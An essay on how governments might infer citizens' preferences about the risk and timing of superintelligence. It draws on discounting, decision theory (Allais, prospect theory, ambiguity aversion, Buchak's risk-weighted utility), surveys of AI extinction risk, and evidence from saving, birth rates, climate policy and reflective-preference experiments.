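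The choice of formula matters fairly little for an early launch of superintelligence. If everyone died in 2035, nine years from now, the deaths would keep 77% of their weight at 3% a year and 53% under the hyperbolic formula with *k* at 0.1. Someone who was firmly against such a launch without discounting would probably still be against it with either formula. The choice matters much more for an extinction in 2300, when the deaths would keep about 1/3,300 of their weight under the first formula and about 1/28 under the second. A preference against that extinction could be negligible or substantial, and a government can't determine which from the surveys.

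## Uncertainty: small chances, vast numbers and unknown odds

Even if a government knew exactly how bad its citizens thought extinction in 2300 would be, it would still need to know how they weigh a small chance of it. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of consistent choice under risk, a person gives each possible outcome a number, called its utility, and multiplies it by the chance of that outcome. They add up the results for each option and choose the option with the highest total. Ruth followed this rule when she accepted up to a 10% risk of losing 90 points for a cure worth 10.

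Under this rule a percentage point of risk counts the same wherever it falls. Many people choose as if it didn't, as the economist Maurice Allais showed in 1953. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, presents Allais's example as a lottery with 100 tickets:

| Gamble | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $5 million | nothing |
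| B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| C | nothing | $5 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $1 million | $1 million |

People tend to prefer B to A and C to D. But A and B pay the same on the first 89 tickets, and so do C and D, so those tickets give no reason to prefer one option to the other in either pair. On the other 11, A pays the same as C and B pays the same as D, so anyone who prefers B to A should also prefer D to C.

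Let *u*(1) be the utility of $1 million and *u*(5) the utility of $5 million, and let the utility of nothing be zero. Preferring B to A requires 0.11 × *u*(1) to be greater than 0.10 × *u*(5), while preferring C to D requires 0.11 × *u*(1) to be the smaller of the two.

Some theorists defend the usual choices. Someone who drew ticket 100 after choosing A would know that she had given up a certain million, and she might regret it for the rest of her life. If that regret counts as part of the outcome, A and C no longer offer the same things on the last eleven tickets, and she can prefer both B and C without contradiction. Some people revise their choices after seeing the conflict, and others keep them.

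### From 1% to nothing

Under expected utility theory, a safety programme that would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero is worth the same as one that would cut it from 11% to 10% in a more dangerous world, because each removes one percentage point.

Ruth should even pay slightly more for the second, because money is useless to the dead. Say that being alive is worth 100 points to her, and that each £1,000 she gives up costs her one point if she lives to miss it. After the first programme she is certain to survive, so she will pay up to £1,000. After the second she still has a 10% chance of dying, in which case the payment costs her nothing, and she will pay up to about £1,110. (If she alone died, her children would inherit the money, but extinction leaves no heirs.)

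Richard Zeckhauser, one of the two economists who imagined the comets, made the same point about Russian roulette. He expected most people to pay much more to remove the only bullet from a gun than to remove one of four. Yet a player who would still face three bullets is less likely to live to use the money, which is a reason to pay more in the second case.

In *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people replace each probability with a decision weight. For a loss with probability *p*, they estimated the weight as *p*^0.69 / (*p*^0.69 + (1 − *p*)^0.69)^(1/0.69). The formula gives these weights:

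| Chance of the loss | Weight |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4% |
| 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 11% | 18% |
| 50% | 45% |

Someone with these weights would value cutting a risk from 1% to zero about four times as highly as cutting it from 11% to 10%, because the first cut removes four points of weight and the second removes only one. The estimates come from 25 graduate students choosing between modest, hypothetical sums of money, so the exact figures may not hold for extinction. Kahneman and Tversky also thought that people sometimes ignore very small chances.

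These weights are hard for a government to follow, because it can often describe the same policy in two ways. Suppose one kind of AI system adds a 1% risk of extinction and all other dangers add 10%. A ban on that system can be described as eliminating the system's risk or as cutting the total risk from 11% to 10%. Ruth might value the ban four times as highly under the first description. Paul Slovic and colleagues found a similar effect with an imaginary vaccine. More people wanted it when it gave full protection against one of two equally common strains than when it worked in half of all cases, although either would have halved their risk.

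The weights would also make Ruth more cautious about superintelligence. Applying them to her loss, and Tversky and Kahneman's similar weights for gains to her cure, lowers the highest risk she will accept from 10% to a little under 4%. A government that believes the true risk is 6% has to decide whether she is misjudging the risk or expressing how much she dreads the outcome, and her answer to a poll would be the same in either case.

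### When nobody knows the odds

So far Ruth has known the chances, but nobody knows them for superintelligence. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts two AI researchers' views on the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI. Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%, while Yann LeCun thinks it is effectively zero.

Researchers' survey answers are less extreme but still vary widely. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports answers to three versions of a question about the chance of human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The versions asked about future AI advances in general, the next 100 years, and people's inability to control advanced AI. According to the *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which ran the survey, every version had a median of 5% or 10%. For the first version, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and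 After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so some researchers must have given far higher figures.

The same paper reports that people attending an event at Harvard about AI risk gave a mean of 50.5% before it began. They had chosen to come, and they answered more than two years later. They picked from ranges such as 40–60%, whereas the researchers could give any number.

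Many people dislike unknown odds even when they have no reason to think them worse, a tendency economists call ambiguity aversion. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. If they thought red was less than 50% likely in the second urn, they should prefer that urn when betting on black. No single estimate of the second urn's contents can therefore explain both choices.

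Suppose Ruth thinks the risk from superintelligence is equally likely to be 1% or 19%. The average is 10%, the most she would accept if she cared only about expected utility. If she dislikes unknown odds, she will give the 19% more weight and refuse. At the extreme, she would judge each option by the worst estimate she finds credible. She would then reject any launch as long as she took Yampolskiy seriously, and whoever decided which experts were credible would in effect decide the policy.

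Waiting has unknown odds too. Nobody knows how much safer ten years of research would make superintelligence, or whether a more reckless government would launch it first. Ruth's dislike of unknown odds favours waiting only if she thinks she knows the consequences of waiting better than those of launching now.

People's dislike of unknown odds also depends on whether they see known odds alongside them. In a 1995 study, Craig Fox and Amos Tversky asked students what they would pay for bets of Ellsberg's kind with a prize of $100. Students who saw both bets offered about $24 for the one with known odds and $15 for the one with unknown odds. Students who saw only one bet offered about $18, whether or not its odds were known. A pollster who mentions a familiar risk such as flying just before asking about AI might therefore create some of the aversion that the poll records.

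Stefan Trautmann and Gijs van de Kuilen reviewed many experiments on unknown odds in 2015 and found that people usually avoid such odds when a loss is unlikely but often prefer them when a loss is likely. Disagreement among experts may therefore give hope to someone who expects catastrophe but alarm someone who thinks it unlikely.

### Numbers too large to feel

People may also fail to respond to the size of a loss. In the best-known study, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. Separate groups read that the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year. Their average offers were $80, $78 and $88, respectively.

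Kahneman and others explained such results by arguing that people imagine one exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil, and offer an amount that reflects how bad that image makes them feel. The number of birds adds little to the image.

Economists still argue about what the study shows. Exxon funded it while facing claims over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, and answers that barely changed with the number of birds would help to discredit the surveys on which such claims relied. Critics also objected that respondents had read that the birds saved would be much less than 1%, less than 1% or about 2% of the total, shares that sound nearly the same. Richard Carson, who defends these surveys, listed more than thirty others in which people were willing to pay more for a larger benefit. Sceptics answered that finding any increase is too easy a test. If people will pay only a tenth more for a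 hundred times the benefit, the amount is still a poor measure of how much they value it.

Few people could spend $8,000 on birds, so nobody should expect the amount they offer to rise a hundredfold. Limited income is a weaker explanation when people value small reductions in their own risk of death. Expected utility theory implies that someone should pay nearly ten times as much to cut her risk of death by 10 in 100,000 as by 1 in 100,000, provided that both sums are small compared with her income. In 1999 James Hammitt and John Graham reviewed surveys that asked such questions and found that the amounts people offered usually rose much less.

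When people judge extinction, they may picture the same scene however many future generations are at stake. Ruth might imagine an empty street and rate the end of humanity as a loss of 10 points, whether it prevents a hundred later generations or a million. That answer would protect her from the conclusion Barnett objects to, that 10^23 possible people outweigh everyone alive. She could defend it if she cares that humanity has some future but hardly minds how long it lasts. But if she would also give 10 points to the loss of a single generation, she has probably reported how she feels about the scene without considering the number of generations.

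### What risk people would accept

The most direct way to learn what people want is to ask what chance of catastrophe they would accept in return for the benefits of AI, or how much they would pay to reduce that chance. The closest surveys do not measure either of these.

*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 94% of 933 Australians expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel puts the risk of commercial flying at 1 in 30 million, far below most experts' estimates of the risk from AI. But people can expect airline safety from AI and still accept a greater risk in exchange for a cure, just as a patient can want a harmless operation and still consent to a dangerous one. The 94% figure also doesn't measure how many people would refuse any risk at all.

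Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* reports Americans' estimates of the chance of extinction from AI this century. The most common estimate was around 1%, the median was 15% and the mean was 26%. If everyone shared Ruth's limit of 10%, people who gave the most common estimate would accept a launch, but a majority would not. These estimates don't show how much risk people would accept, since two people who both say 15% may have very different limits.

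Even people's beliefs about the chance of extinction depend on the format in which they answer. Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was a few per cent among people who gave a percentage, but less than one in a million among those who saw examples of rare events and then gave odds of "1 in" some number. A question about acceptable risk would probably have the same problem, since someone who wants to say "hardly any" might write 1% in one format and one in a million in the other.

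The thresholds Coleman and colleagues found for making extinction prevention the top priority are also unstable, since the median halved when people considered a risk to one city first. Someone can refuse to accept a 5% risk of extinction and still think hospitals should take priority.

Calculating people's willingness to pay, instead of asking them about it, avoids these problems. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* starts from the value American policymakers place on a life, roughly $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head. If the danger falls within the next two decades, spending 5% of national output a year to reduce it could be justified.

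The calculation uses only the value of existing lives, so it would favour heavy spending even if nobody cared about later generations. But it assumes that a person who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 in 100 risk. Many people don't have $100,000, and nobody has asked them what else they would give up.

None of these figures is sound evidence of the risk that people would accept. A better survey would state the benefits on offer and what people would lose by waiting, and let them answer zero. It would also give some groups percentages and others odds, and vary the size of the risk between groups, to see whether the answers changed as they should.

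### Deferring to cautious people

Suppose such a survey found that most people were very cautious. Expected utility theory lets them give a bad outcome a very low utility, but it doesn't let them give that outcome more weight than its probability just for being the worst possible one. The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks people can rationally do this. In her theory, a gamble with two outcomes is worth the utility of the worse one plus *r*(*p*) times the extra utility of the better one, where *p* is the chance of the better outcome and *r* expresses the person's attitude to risk. If *r*(*p*) is *p*, the result is expected utility. If it is *p*^2, a 50% chance of doing better counts for only 25%.

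With more than two outcomes, the gain in value from each outcome to the next better one is multiplied by *r*(*p*), where *p* is the chance of doing at least as well as the better one. This weighting makes the usual answers to Allais consistent. If *r*(*p*) = *p*^2, anyone for whom $5 million is between about 1.2 and 3 times as good as $1 million will prefer both B and C.

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) applies this theory to humanity's survival. He imagines that humanity might last another billion years, with ten billion people alive at a time, in either extraordinary happiness or unremitting misery. He puts the chance of the happy future at 1 in 100,000 and the miserable one at 1 in 10 million, and assumes that one is as good as the other is bad. A middling future is much more likely than either, and the chance of extinction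 within a century is 1 in 100. By expected utility, preventing extinction is well worth the money, because it is far more likely to lead to the happy future than to the miserable one.

Pettigrew then assumes a moderately cautious person, with *r*(*p*) = *p*^1.5, who would value a 50% chance of seeing 100 new species of bird about as much as seeing 35 for certain. For her, the happy future has a weight of about 1 in 32 million and the miserable one about 1 in 7 million. The misery counts nearly five times as much as the happiness, although it is a hundred times less likely. She should therefore give her money to a charity that works for a painless end to humanity rather than one that tries to prevent extinction.

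Pettigrew thinks people want humanity to continue in a way that is good on balance, so a billion years of misery would not satisfy that wish. He is probably right. If so, people's strong wish for humanity to continue doesn't add to the value of every long future, and a poll in which they call extinction bad can't settle what they would say about a gamble between happiness and misery.

Pettigrew's argument also covers people who aren't cautious themselves. He imagines eight roped climbers who all care equally about reaching the summit and avoiding injury. Five would risk the last dangerous stretch and three would turn back, but the leader has no time to ask them. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, and concludes that anyone who exposes a group to possible harm should give extra weight to its more cautious members. Since most people seem to be cautious, he argues that even a philanthropist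 who is willing to take risks may have to support a painless end to humanity. He leaves open whether to accept this conclusion or reject the moral theory that led to it. Buchak's *Weighing the risks of climate change* argues that climate policy should also put more weight on the worse consequences, partly because we don't know the attitudes of the future people it will affect.

Mogensen objects that Pettigrew's method doesn't respect people's attitudes to risk. Pettigrew discusses a case that illustrates this in his reply, *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023). Asa and Bea can each have 2 units of well-being for certain, or they can face a gamble that gives 5 units to one of them and nothing to the other, with equal chances. Both are cautious and prefer the certain 2. But the gamble always produces a total of 5, against 4 for the safe option, so anyone who applies Asa and Bea's caution to the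 total will choose the gamble, which neither Asa nor Bea wants.

Pettigrew answers that he has to justify to Asa and Bea only the attitude to risk that he uses. He says his problem differs from theirs because morality already requires him to care about the total. Mogensen finds this unpersuasive, and I think Mogensen's position is stronger. If the reason for using their attitude to risk is respect for them, it is strange to override what they both want for themselves.

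Mogensen would instead work out how good each option is for each person, given that person's own caution, and then combine the results. This works for Asa and Bea but fails for the distant future. Someone who might never be born has no level of well-being in the outcomes where she doesn't exist, so we can't say how good the whole gamble is for her. We could limit the method to people who will exist whatever we do, but that would leave out almost everyone in later generations.

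Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, add that a decision can determine how cautious future people are. They imagine a woman choosing when to have a child. If she has one in her turbulent twenties, the child will be either very happy or very unhappy and will grow up timid. If she waits until her settled thirties, she will have a different child, who will certainly be fairly content and will grow up bold. A timid attitude to risk favours waiting and a bold one favours the gamble, so whichever child she has, the other choice is better by that child's attitude to risk.

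They also explain the climbers differently. The leader should turn back because going on would expose people to serious harm without their consent. Someone whose greatest fear is a miserable future would still do better to work directly against tyranny or war than to try to end humanity. Most people would refuse to take part in such an attempt, so it would hardly be painless, and it might make the miserable future more likely.

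Most of these difficulties disappear for a government that follows only the preferences of its living citizens, because those citizens exist whatever it decides. If Ruth has the caution that Pettigrew describes, the highest risk of death she will accept for her cure falls from 10% to about 7%, and the government can respect that limit. But her caution counts against superintelligence only if the worst outcome she has in mind is that it kills everyone. If she most fears that people will live on for ages under a cruel regime, and she thinks a ban makes that more likely, the same caution could lead her to accept the launch.

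## What saving, spending and birth rates show

People can tell a pollster that extinction would be terrible without giving anything up, so Barnett looks first at what they do. They discount the future and save little. They are having fewer children than ever, which suggests to him that they care less and less about having descendants. Politicians argue almost entirely about people alive today. Climate change is the main exception, but emissions keep rising after decades of debate because demand for cheap fossil fuels has outweighed concern about the climate.

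Bostrom partly agrees. In the thread under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that governments come closer to benefiting their existing citizens than to benefiting all possible future people equally. He thinks governments may even take more from later generations than they give, because they borrow to pay for today's consumption.

### Saving and giving

Barnett has argued that if people valued humanity far more than their own well-being, parents would pass most of their income on to their descendants or to humanity as a whole. Parents clearly don't do this. In recent years, American households have saved around 5% of their after-tax income, and much of that pays for their own retirement. In 1987 the economist Michael Hurd found that retired Americans with children ran down their wealth at least as fast as those without.

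Many people do want to leave something behind. Wojciech Kopczuk and Joseph Lupton estimated in 2007 that about three quarters of elderly single Americans want to, and that this wish accounts for roughly half of the wealth this group will leave. The rest is presumably money they kept in case they lived longer.

We can't learn much from either finding about people's preferences on extinction. Most bequests go to people the giver knows. Later generations will probably be richer than we are, so someone who cares about them may see no reason to leave them money, and an inheritance can't help them if humanity has died out. Spending on preventing extinction would be a better test, but it has a different problem.

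Suppose humanity faces a danger 200 years from now, too late to kill anyone Ruth knows. She and her neighbour Martin each earn £40,000 a year, save £2,000 of it for retirement and give nothing to research on the danger. Martin doesn't care what happens to humanity after his grandchildren are dead. Ruth cares so much that she would give up £200,000, nearly everything she owns, to guarantee humanity's survival.

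A gift of £1,000 to the best research would lower the chance of extinction by one in five billion. Ruth values that reduction at far less than a penny, so she keeps the money, as Martin does. She would give it only if she valued humanity's survival at more than £5 trillion. An economist therefore could not tell from their bank statements which of them cared about humanity's survival.

Now suppose the government proposes to charge 50 million taxpayers £1,000 each for the same research, which would lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point. Ruth supports the tax because that reduction is worth £2,000 to her. Martin opposes it. Economists call humanity's survival a public good, because people benefit from it whether or not they have paid. Each person has little reason to pay alone, even when everyone would gain if all paid.

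Referendums come closer to the choice about the tax, since the result binds everyone. In 2021 Swiss voters narrowly rejected a climate law that would have made driving and flying more expensive. Two years later, 59% of them approved a law that set a target of net zero emissions by 2050 and relied on subsidies instead of new taxes. This is how people would vote if they cared about the future but not very much. But Switzerland produces only a tiny share of the world's emissions, so even a united Swiss electorate could do little to limit climate change.

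### Birth rates

The evidence on births has become more striking since Barnett wrote. The global average fell from over five births per woman in the 1960s to about 2.25 in 2023, according to Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy*. In August 2026, Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* reported that the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick had concluded that humanity is probably already below replacement fertility, the number of births per woman that keeps a population constant.

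Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* that they put that number at about 2.20 for the whole world and expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056. The United Nations expects a peak of 10.3 billion in the 2080s. According to *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*, the two economists also warn that the gap between fertility and replacement may be smaller than the margin of error, but they are more confident that fertility is still falling.

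Barnett is right about the trend, but birth rates are a poor measure of concern for humanity. Using them that way implies two things that hardly anyone would believe. People in the 1960s would have cared more than twice as much about the future as people do now, and Africans, who have 4.0 births per woman in Pew Research Center's figures, would care about twice as much as Asians, who have 1.9.

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that the recent fall in birth rates has come mostly in low- and middle-income countries, and among poorer and less educated women. None of the usual explanations fits this pattern, so they conjecture that modern life makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. Someone can want a large family as much as her grandmother did and still have a smaller one because a large family is harder for her to raise.

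Many people say they want more children than they expect to have. UNFPA (2025), the United Nations agency for population and reproductive health, reports a survey in 14 countries in which one in five people expected not to have the number they wanted. More than half named economic barriers. Among people over 50, 40% said they had not had the number they wanted, although some of them may have had too many, since one in three adults reported an unintended pregnancy.

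According to Global Issues' *Social and economic barriers, not choice, driving global fertility crisis* (2025), 19% gave fears about the future, such as climate change and war, as a reason for having fewer children than they would like. Barnett's measure would count these people as caring less about posterity, but some of them are probably having fewer children because they worry about the lives those children would lead.

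But cost can't be the whole explanation. Singapore committed nearly S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood in its 2026 budget. That is more than S$230,000 for every baby born there in a year, although much of it presumably goes to families with older children. Yet its fertility rate fell to a record low of 0.87 in 2025. Aris treats Singapore as a test of the theory that people would have more children if they could afford them, and the result suggests that many Singaporeans want other things more than another child.

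Barnett may therefore be right that having a family has become less of a priority. But people can want humanity to last without wanting children themselves, just as people who never learn an instrument can want music to continue. A couple without children can rely on other couples to have them, because one more birth makes no visible difference to whether humanity survives.

Low fertility also takes a very long time to end a population. Thompson's *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think* gives the example of Thailand, where the population would fall from 63 million to 2 million if the fertility rate stayed at 0.8 for 200 years without immigration. Birth rates would be much better evidence of people's preferences about the long-term future if people kept having few children when everyone knew that only a few thousand people were left, but nobody has yet faced that choice.

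### Climate, nuclear waste and debt

Habryka looks at governments and reaches the opposite conclusion to Barnett's. In the thread under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that voters and governments put enormous weight on people not yet conceived. Governments plan decades ahead in climate rules and hundreds of years ahead for nuclear waste. He thinks they may even give the future too much weight, given how badly they predict it. Where they do focus on the short term, he blames poor foresight rather than a lack of care.

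Nuclear waste is his best example. American regulators set radiation limits covering the next million years for a planned store under Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Regulators who discounted deaths at 3% a year would have had no reason to set limits so far ahead.

But acting on this concern for the distant future cost little. Power companies paid a tenth of a cent towards disposal for each kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity, or about $10 a year for a typical household that used only nuclear power. The government abandoned the site around 2010 after long opposition in Nevada and stopped collecting the fee in 2014. Most of the waste is still at the power stations. Bostrom replied to Habryka that governments spend much less on nuclear waste and climate change than on amenities for people now living. If the limits reflect a preference about distant generations, it looks firm, but people seem willing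 to spend little on it. The limits may also partly reflect the fears of people who live near the waste today.

Climate policy is harder to interpret. The world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels reached a record in 2025, as Barnett would expect, but Britain's greenhouse gas emissions have fallen to less than half their 1990 level, partly because factories moved abroad. Each country pays for its own cuts and shares the benefit with everyone else, so global emissions could keep rising even if most people cared a great deal about the future. Emissions cuts also don't prove much concern for the unborn, since today's children will live through much of the warming.

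Bostrom's point about debt also needs qualifying. Future taxpayers will inherit the debt, but other people in their generation will inherit the bonds, and all of them may use the railways and vaccines that the borrowing paid for. Debt burdens that generation more clearly when a government borrows to consume, leaving less for investment, or when it owes the money abroad.

The economist Robert Barro argued in 1974 that if each generation cares about the welfare of the next, parents will respond to public debt by leaving larger bequests, which cancel the burden on their children. His argument has the same structure as the one that led from Ruth's love for her children to concern for all her descendants. Many later studies found that households offset only part of the debt. This is some evidence that concern for later generations is weaker in practice than in Barro's theory, although some parents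 have no money to spare and others expect their children to be richer than they are.

Poor foresight doesn't excuse governments as fully as Habryka claims. Social Security's trustees have warned since the 1990s that its reserves will run out, usually in or near the 2030s. They can predict this fairly well because the future pensioners are already alive. Congress still hasn't agreed on how to cover the shortfall. But the people it is neglecting are living voters, so the delay doesn't show that it is indifferent to people not yet born.

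Habryka himself says that extinction is one of the few things whose distant effects are easy to predict, because a country no longer exists once everyone in it is dead. If poor foresight were all that kept governments from spending on the long-term future, we would expect them to spend heavily on preventing extinction. But the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in *The Precipice* (2020) that the international body responsible for the ban on biological weapons had a yearly budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant.

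Habryka could answer that governments can predict what extinction would mean but not how likely it is. Indifference to later generations is in any case a poor explanation for such a small budget. An engineered plague that killed everyone would also kill today's voters and their children, and given the value American policymakers place on a life, self-interest alone would justify spending far more. If the budget were evidence that people don't care about humanity's future, it would also be evidence that they barely care about their own survival. It is more likely that most voters either never think about the danger or assume that someone else is dealing with it.

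### What behaviour can rule out

The public-good explanation works for Ruth because her concern, though strong, has a limit. It would not work for someone who valued every future person as much as a person alive today. If humanity's survival meant 10^23 future lives, the number Barnett uses, lowering the chance of extinction by one in five billion would save 20 trillion lives on average. With only 100 billion future lives, the same reduction would still save 20 lives on average. Such a person would find £1,000 a small price whether or not anyone else paid, and would keep giving until she had little left to spare.

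Almost nobody lives like this, so unless people think such a gift would achieve nothing, they can't be giving all future people equal weight when they make choices. Habryka accepts this and guesses that he doesn't give them equal weight either.

People don't give equal weight to living strangers, however, and Bostrom observes in the same exchange that voters care relatively little about what happens in other countries. Ruth could probably save a child's life abroad for a few thousand pounds, but she buys a new kitchen instead. She might still firmly oppose her government if it planned an experiment with a 10% chance of killing everyone in that child's country, whatever the experiment promised her.

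Ruth's spending shows how much she will give up to help strangers, but it is a poor guide to the risks she would let someone else impose on them. A government deciding whether to permit superintelligence needs to know about those risks. Ruth and Martin have the same savings and have made the same donations, yet she may have a firm preference against extinction and he may have none.

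## What reflection changes

Ruth and Martin might want something different from what they want now if they had good information and enough time to think. People who believe that the public cares about humanity's future can appeal to these reflective preferences when polls and spending don't support their view. But a government that relied on them would need a reason to put what Ruth would prefer above what she prefers now, and a way to find out what she would prefer.

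### Why a considered preference might count for more

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls described a method he called reflective equilibrium. A person starts with the moral judgements she is most sure of when she is calm and well informed, and looks for principles that explain them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, she revises whichever convinces her less, and continues until they fit. Ruth did a little of this when she appealed to consent to explain why she had joined the drug trial but refused the gamble with everyone's lives.

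She can defend the result, and she is less likely to drop it the next time someone points out an inconsistency. But two people can use the method carefully, both reach equilibrium, and still disagree. Ruth might accept each step of the argument about her descendants and conclude that an extinction in 2300 matters to her. Martin might find the same steps plausible but the conclusion absurd, and decide that he doesn't care about all his children's wishes after all.

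In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", which meant thinking vividly and repeatedly about all the relevant facts. A man who has feared dogs since one bit him at age three may lose the fear once he has pictured often enough how harmless most dogs are. Indifference to deaths in 2300 might fade in the same way if people could picture those deaths as clearly as deaths next year.

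Vivid thinking can also corrupt. Allan Gibbard imagined an honest official who would start taking bribes if he dwelt on everything the money could buy. The official would acquire no false beliefs, but few of us would say he had found out what he really wanted.

In 1986, Peter Railton asked what a fully informed version of a person would want for the actual one. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, but he is dehydrated and milk would make him worse. If he knew this, he would want his actual self to drink clear liquids. The distinction matters because a fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to see a doctor, even though he would have no use for one himself.

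Brandt and Railton mainly asked what is rational or good for one person, and what happens to humanity after Ruth's death may not affect how well her own life goes. A government can still use their idea if it thinks her wishes count simply because they are hers. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, assume that people should try to satisfy the moral preferences they would have after idealised reflection. They add that people will want to reflect in different ways. One person might want to become far more intelligent and spend millions of years in philosophical discussion, while another might want to keep most of her present intuitions and learn a few facts. So a government would need to know what kind of reflection Ruth would trust before it could ask what she would prefer on reflection.

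### Whether the informed person is still Ruth

David Sobel objected in 1994 that nobody could be fully informed in the way these theories require. To compare two lives properly, Ruth's idealised self must know what each is like from the inside, but knowing one life can make it impossible to know another that way. A woman in a closed religious community may value her life partly because she has never seriously considered another. An adviser who has lived fifty lives can't feel what she feels. Sobel discusses letting the adviser live each life in turn, forget it before the next one begins, and recover all the memories at the end. He doubts this would help, because the adviser might then remember several incompatible outlooks and have no neutral one from which to rank the lives.

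The order in which the adviser learns things may also affect which option she favours. Suppose Ruth spends Monday on a ward for people with Alzheimer's disease and Tuesday reading about the last children on Earth. By Tuesday night she might favour waiting, but if the days had been reversed, she might have favoured an early launch. The theories would need to specify which order is correct, and there seems to be no reason to prefer either order.

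Connie Rosati raised a related worry in 1995. Someone who knew what every life open to Ruth would be like, and every fact that might bear on her choices, would have a very different character from Ruth's. Ruth could reasonably ask why she should adopt this person's wishes any more than a clever stranger's. Railton can reply that the informed Ruth is supposed to advise the actual Ruth, taking her actual character into account. But the adviser would still judge what is good advice by her own changed concerns.

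These objections are stronger for some of the things Ruth might want to know than for others. She can understand, without experiencing life in 2300, that people then won't want to be killed. But she would need something like that experience to weigh ten more years with her mother against thousands of years of a civilisation she can barely imagine, and Sobel's objection seems to me very strong there.

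A government could rely on a shorter period of reflection, such as the two weeks of reading that Ruth did earlier. Her views after two weeks would still be recognizably her own, but anyone who disliked her conclusion could say that a third week would have changed it.

That leaves Barnett's question of how anyone could know what people would value on reflection. Researchers can't observe what people would value if they were fully informed, but they can give people an argument, a delay or a second chance to answer, and record whether their answers change, in which direction, and for how long. Most of these experiments are about money.

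### Second thoughts about lotteries

At a conference in Paris in 1952, Allais asked Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern expected utility theory, to choose between his lotteries. Savage gave the usual inconsistent answers. He later changed one of them after thinking it over, and wrote that he had corrected an error. If most people would do the same, the inconsistent answers are mistakes, and the preferences people hold after reflection are consistent.

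In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether reflection changed the choices of 29 students. The students answered questions like Allais's, read an argument against whatever they had chosen, and then chose again. The Allais pattern was still the most common one. The sample was small and the students were choosing between imaginary sums, but researchers at the University of Osnabrück have since run a similar test on 147 people with real payments. The share who broke Savage's rule was about 41% both before and after reading an argument.

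That total stayed steady even though 44% of the sample changed sides. Of the 60 people who broke the rule at first and read the case for it, 32 began to obey it. Of the 87 who obeyed it at first and read the case for breaking it, 33 began to break it, nearly all in the way that Allais had defended. If the researchers had handed out only one of the two arguments, they could have reported that reflection leads people towards Savage or towards Allais, depending on which argument they chose.

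Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, showed 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, six standard rules of consistent choice and asked whether they wanted each rule to determine their choices or preferred to choose for themselves. About 85% chose the rule. Only about 10% did so for deliberately perverse rules, such as one requiring anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer C to A. The participants then made 33 choices between lotteries worth up to $30. Those who had endorsed a rule broke it about as often as those who had not.

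When the participants saw a conflict between a rule and their choices, they could change the choices, drop the rule, change both or do nothing. They changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, dropped the rule in 13% and did nothing in 37%.

The average hides some large differences between the rules. One rule forbids cycles of preference. Another, independence, requires someone who prefers A to B to still prefer A when both carry the same chance of yielding the same third outcome instead. The usual answers to the Allais paradox break this rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested independence, and a version that reverses its conclusion, on 500 people online. The table leaves out the few cases in which people did something else.

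| Rule that people had endorsed and then broken | Changed their choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cycles (laboratory) | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence (laboratory) | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Independence (online) | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Reverse of independence (online) | 31% | 22% | 41% |

Most people apparently regard a cycle in their preferences as a mistake. The evidence on independence is much weaker, because online participants were just as ready to revise their choices to fit the perverse rule as to fit independence. Only the quarter of them who had endorsed the perverse rule faced a conflict between it and their choices, and they tended to understand the instructions less well. Even so, some participants must have revised their choices because they deferred to whatever rule was on the screen. People with below-average scores on a short reasoning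 test were twice as likely to change their choices to fit independence as to drop it, while people with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either.

The argument about descendants also contains a general rule, "I care about what my children care about". Most parents would probably endorse this rule on its own. When they saw that it implied caring about strangers in the year 3000, some would start to care about the strangers, some would drop the rule, and many might leave the conflict unresolved. A pollster who recorded only their agreement with each step could not tell these groups apart.

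### Choosing again a few weeks later

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 students at Cornell University to choose between imaginary investments that would determine how much they could spend each year in retirement. The same pair came up in several forms, including one that showed a gamble unfolding in stages and another that gave the overall chances. Of the students who later returned for a second session, 26% had at first answered differently in those two forms. The software then showed students their conflicting answers side by side, asked whether it made sense to choose differently, and let them revise.

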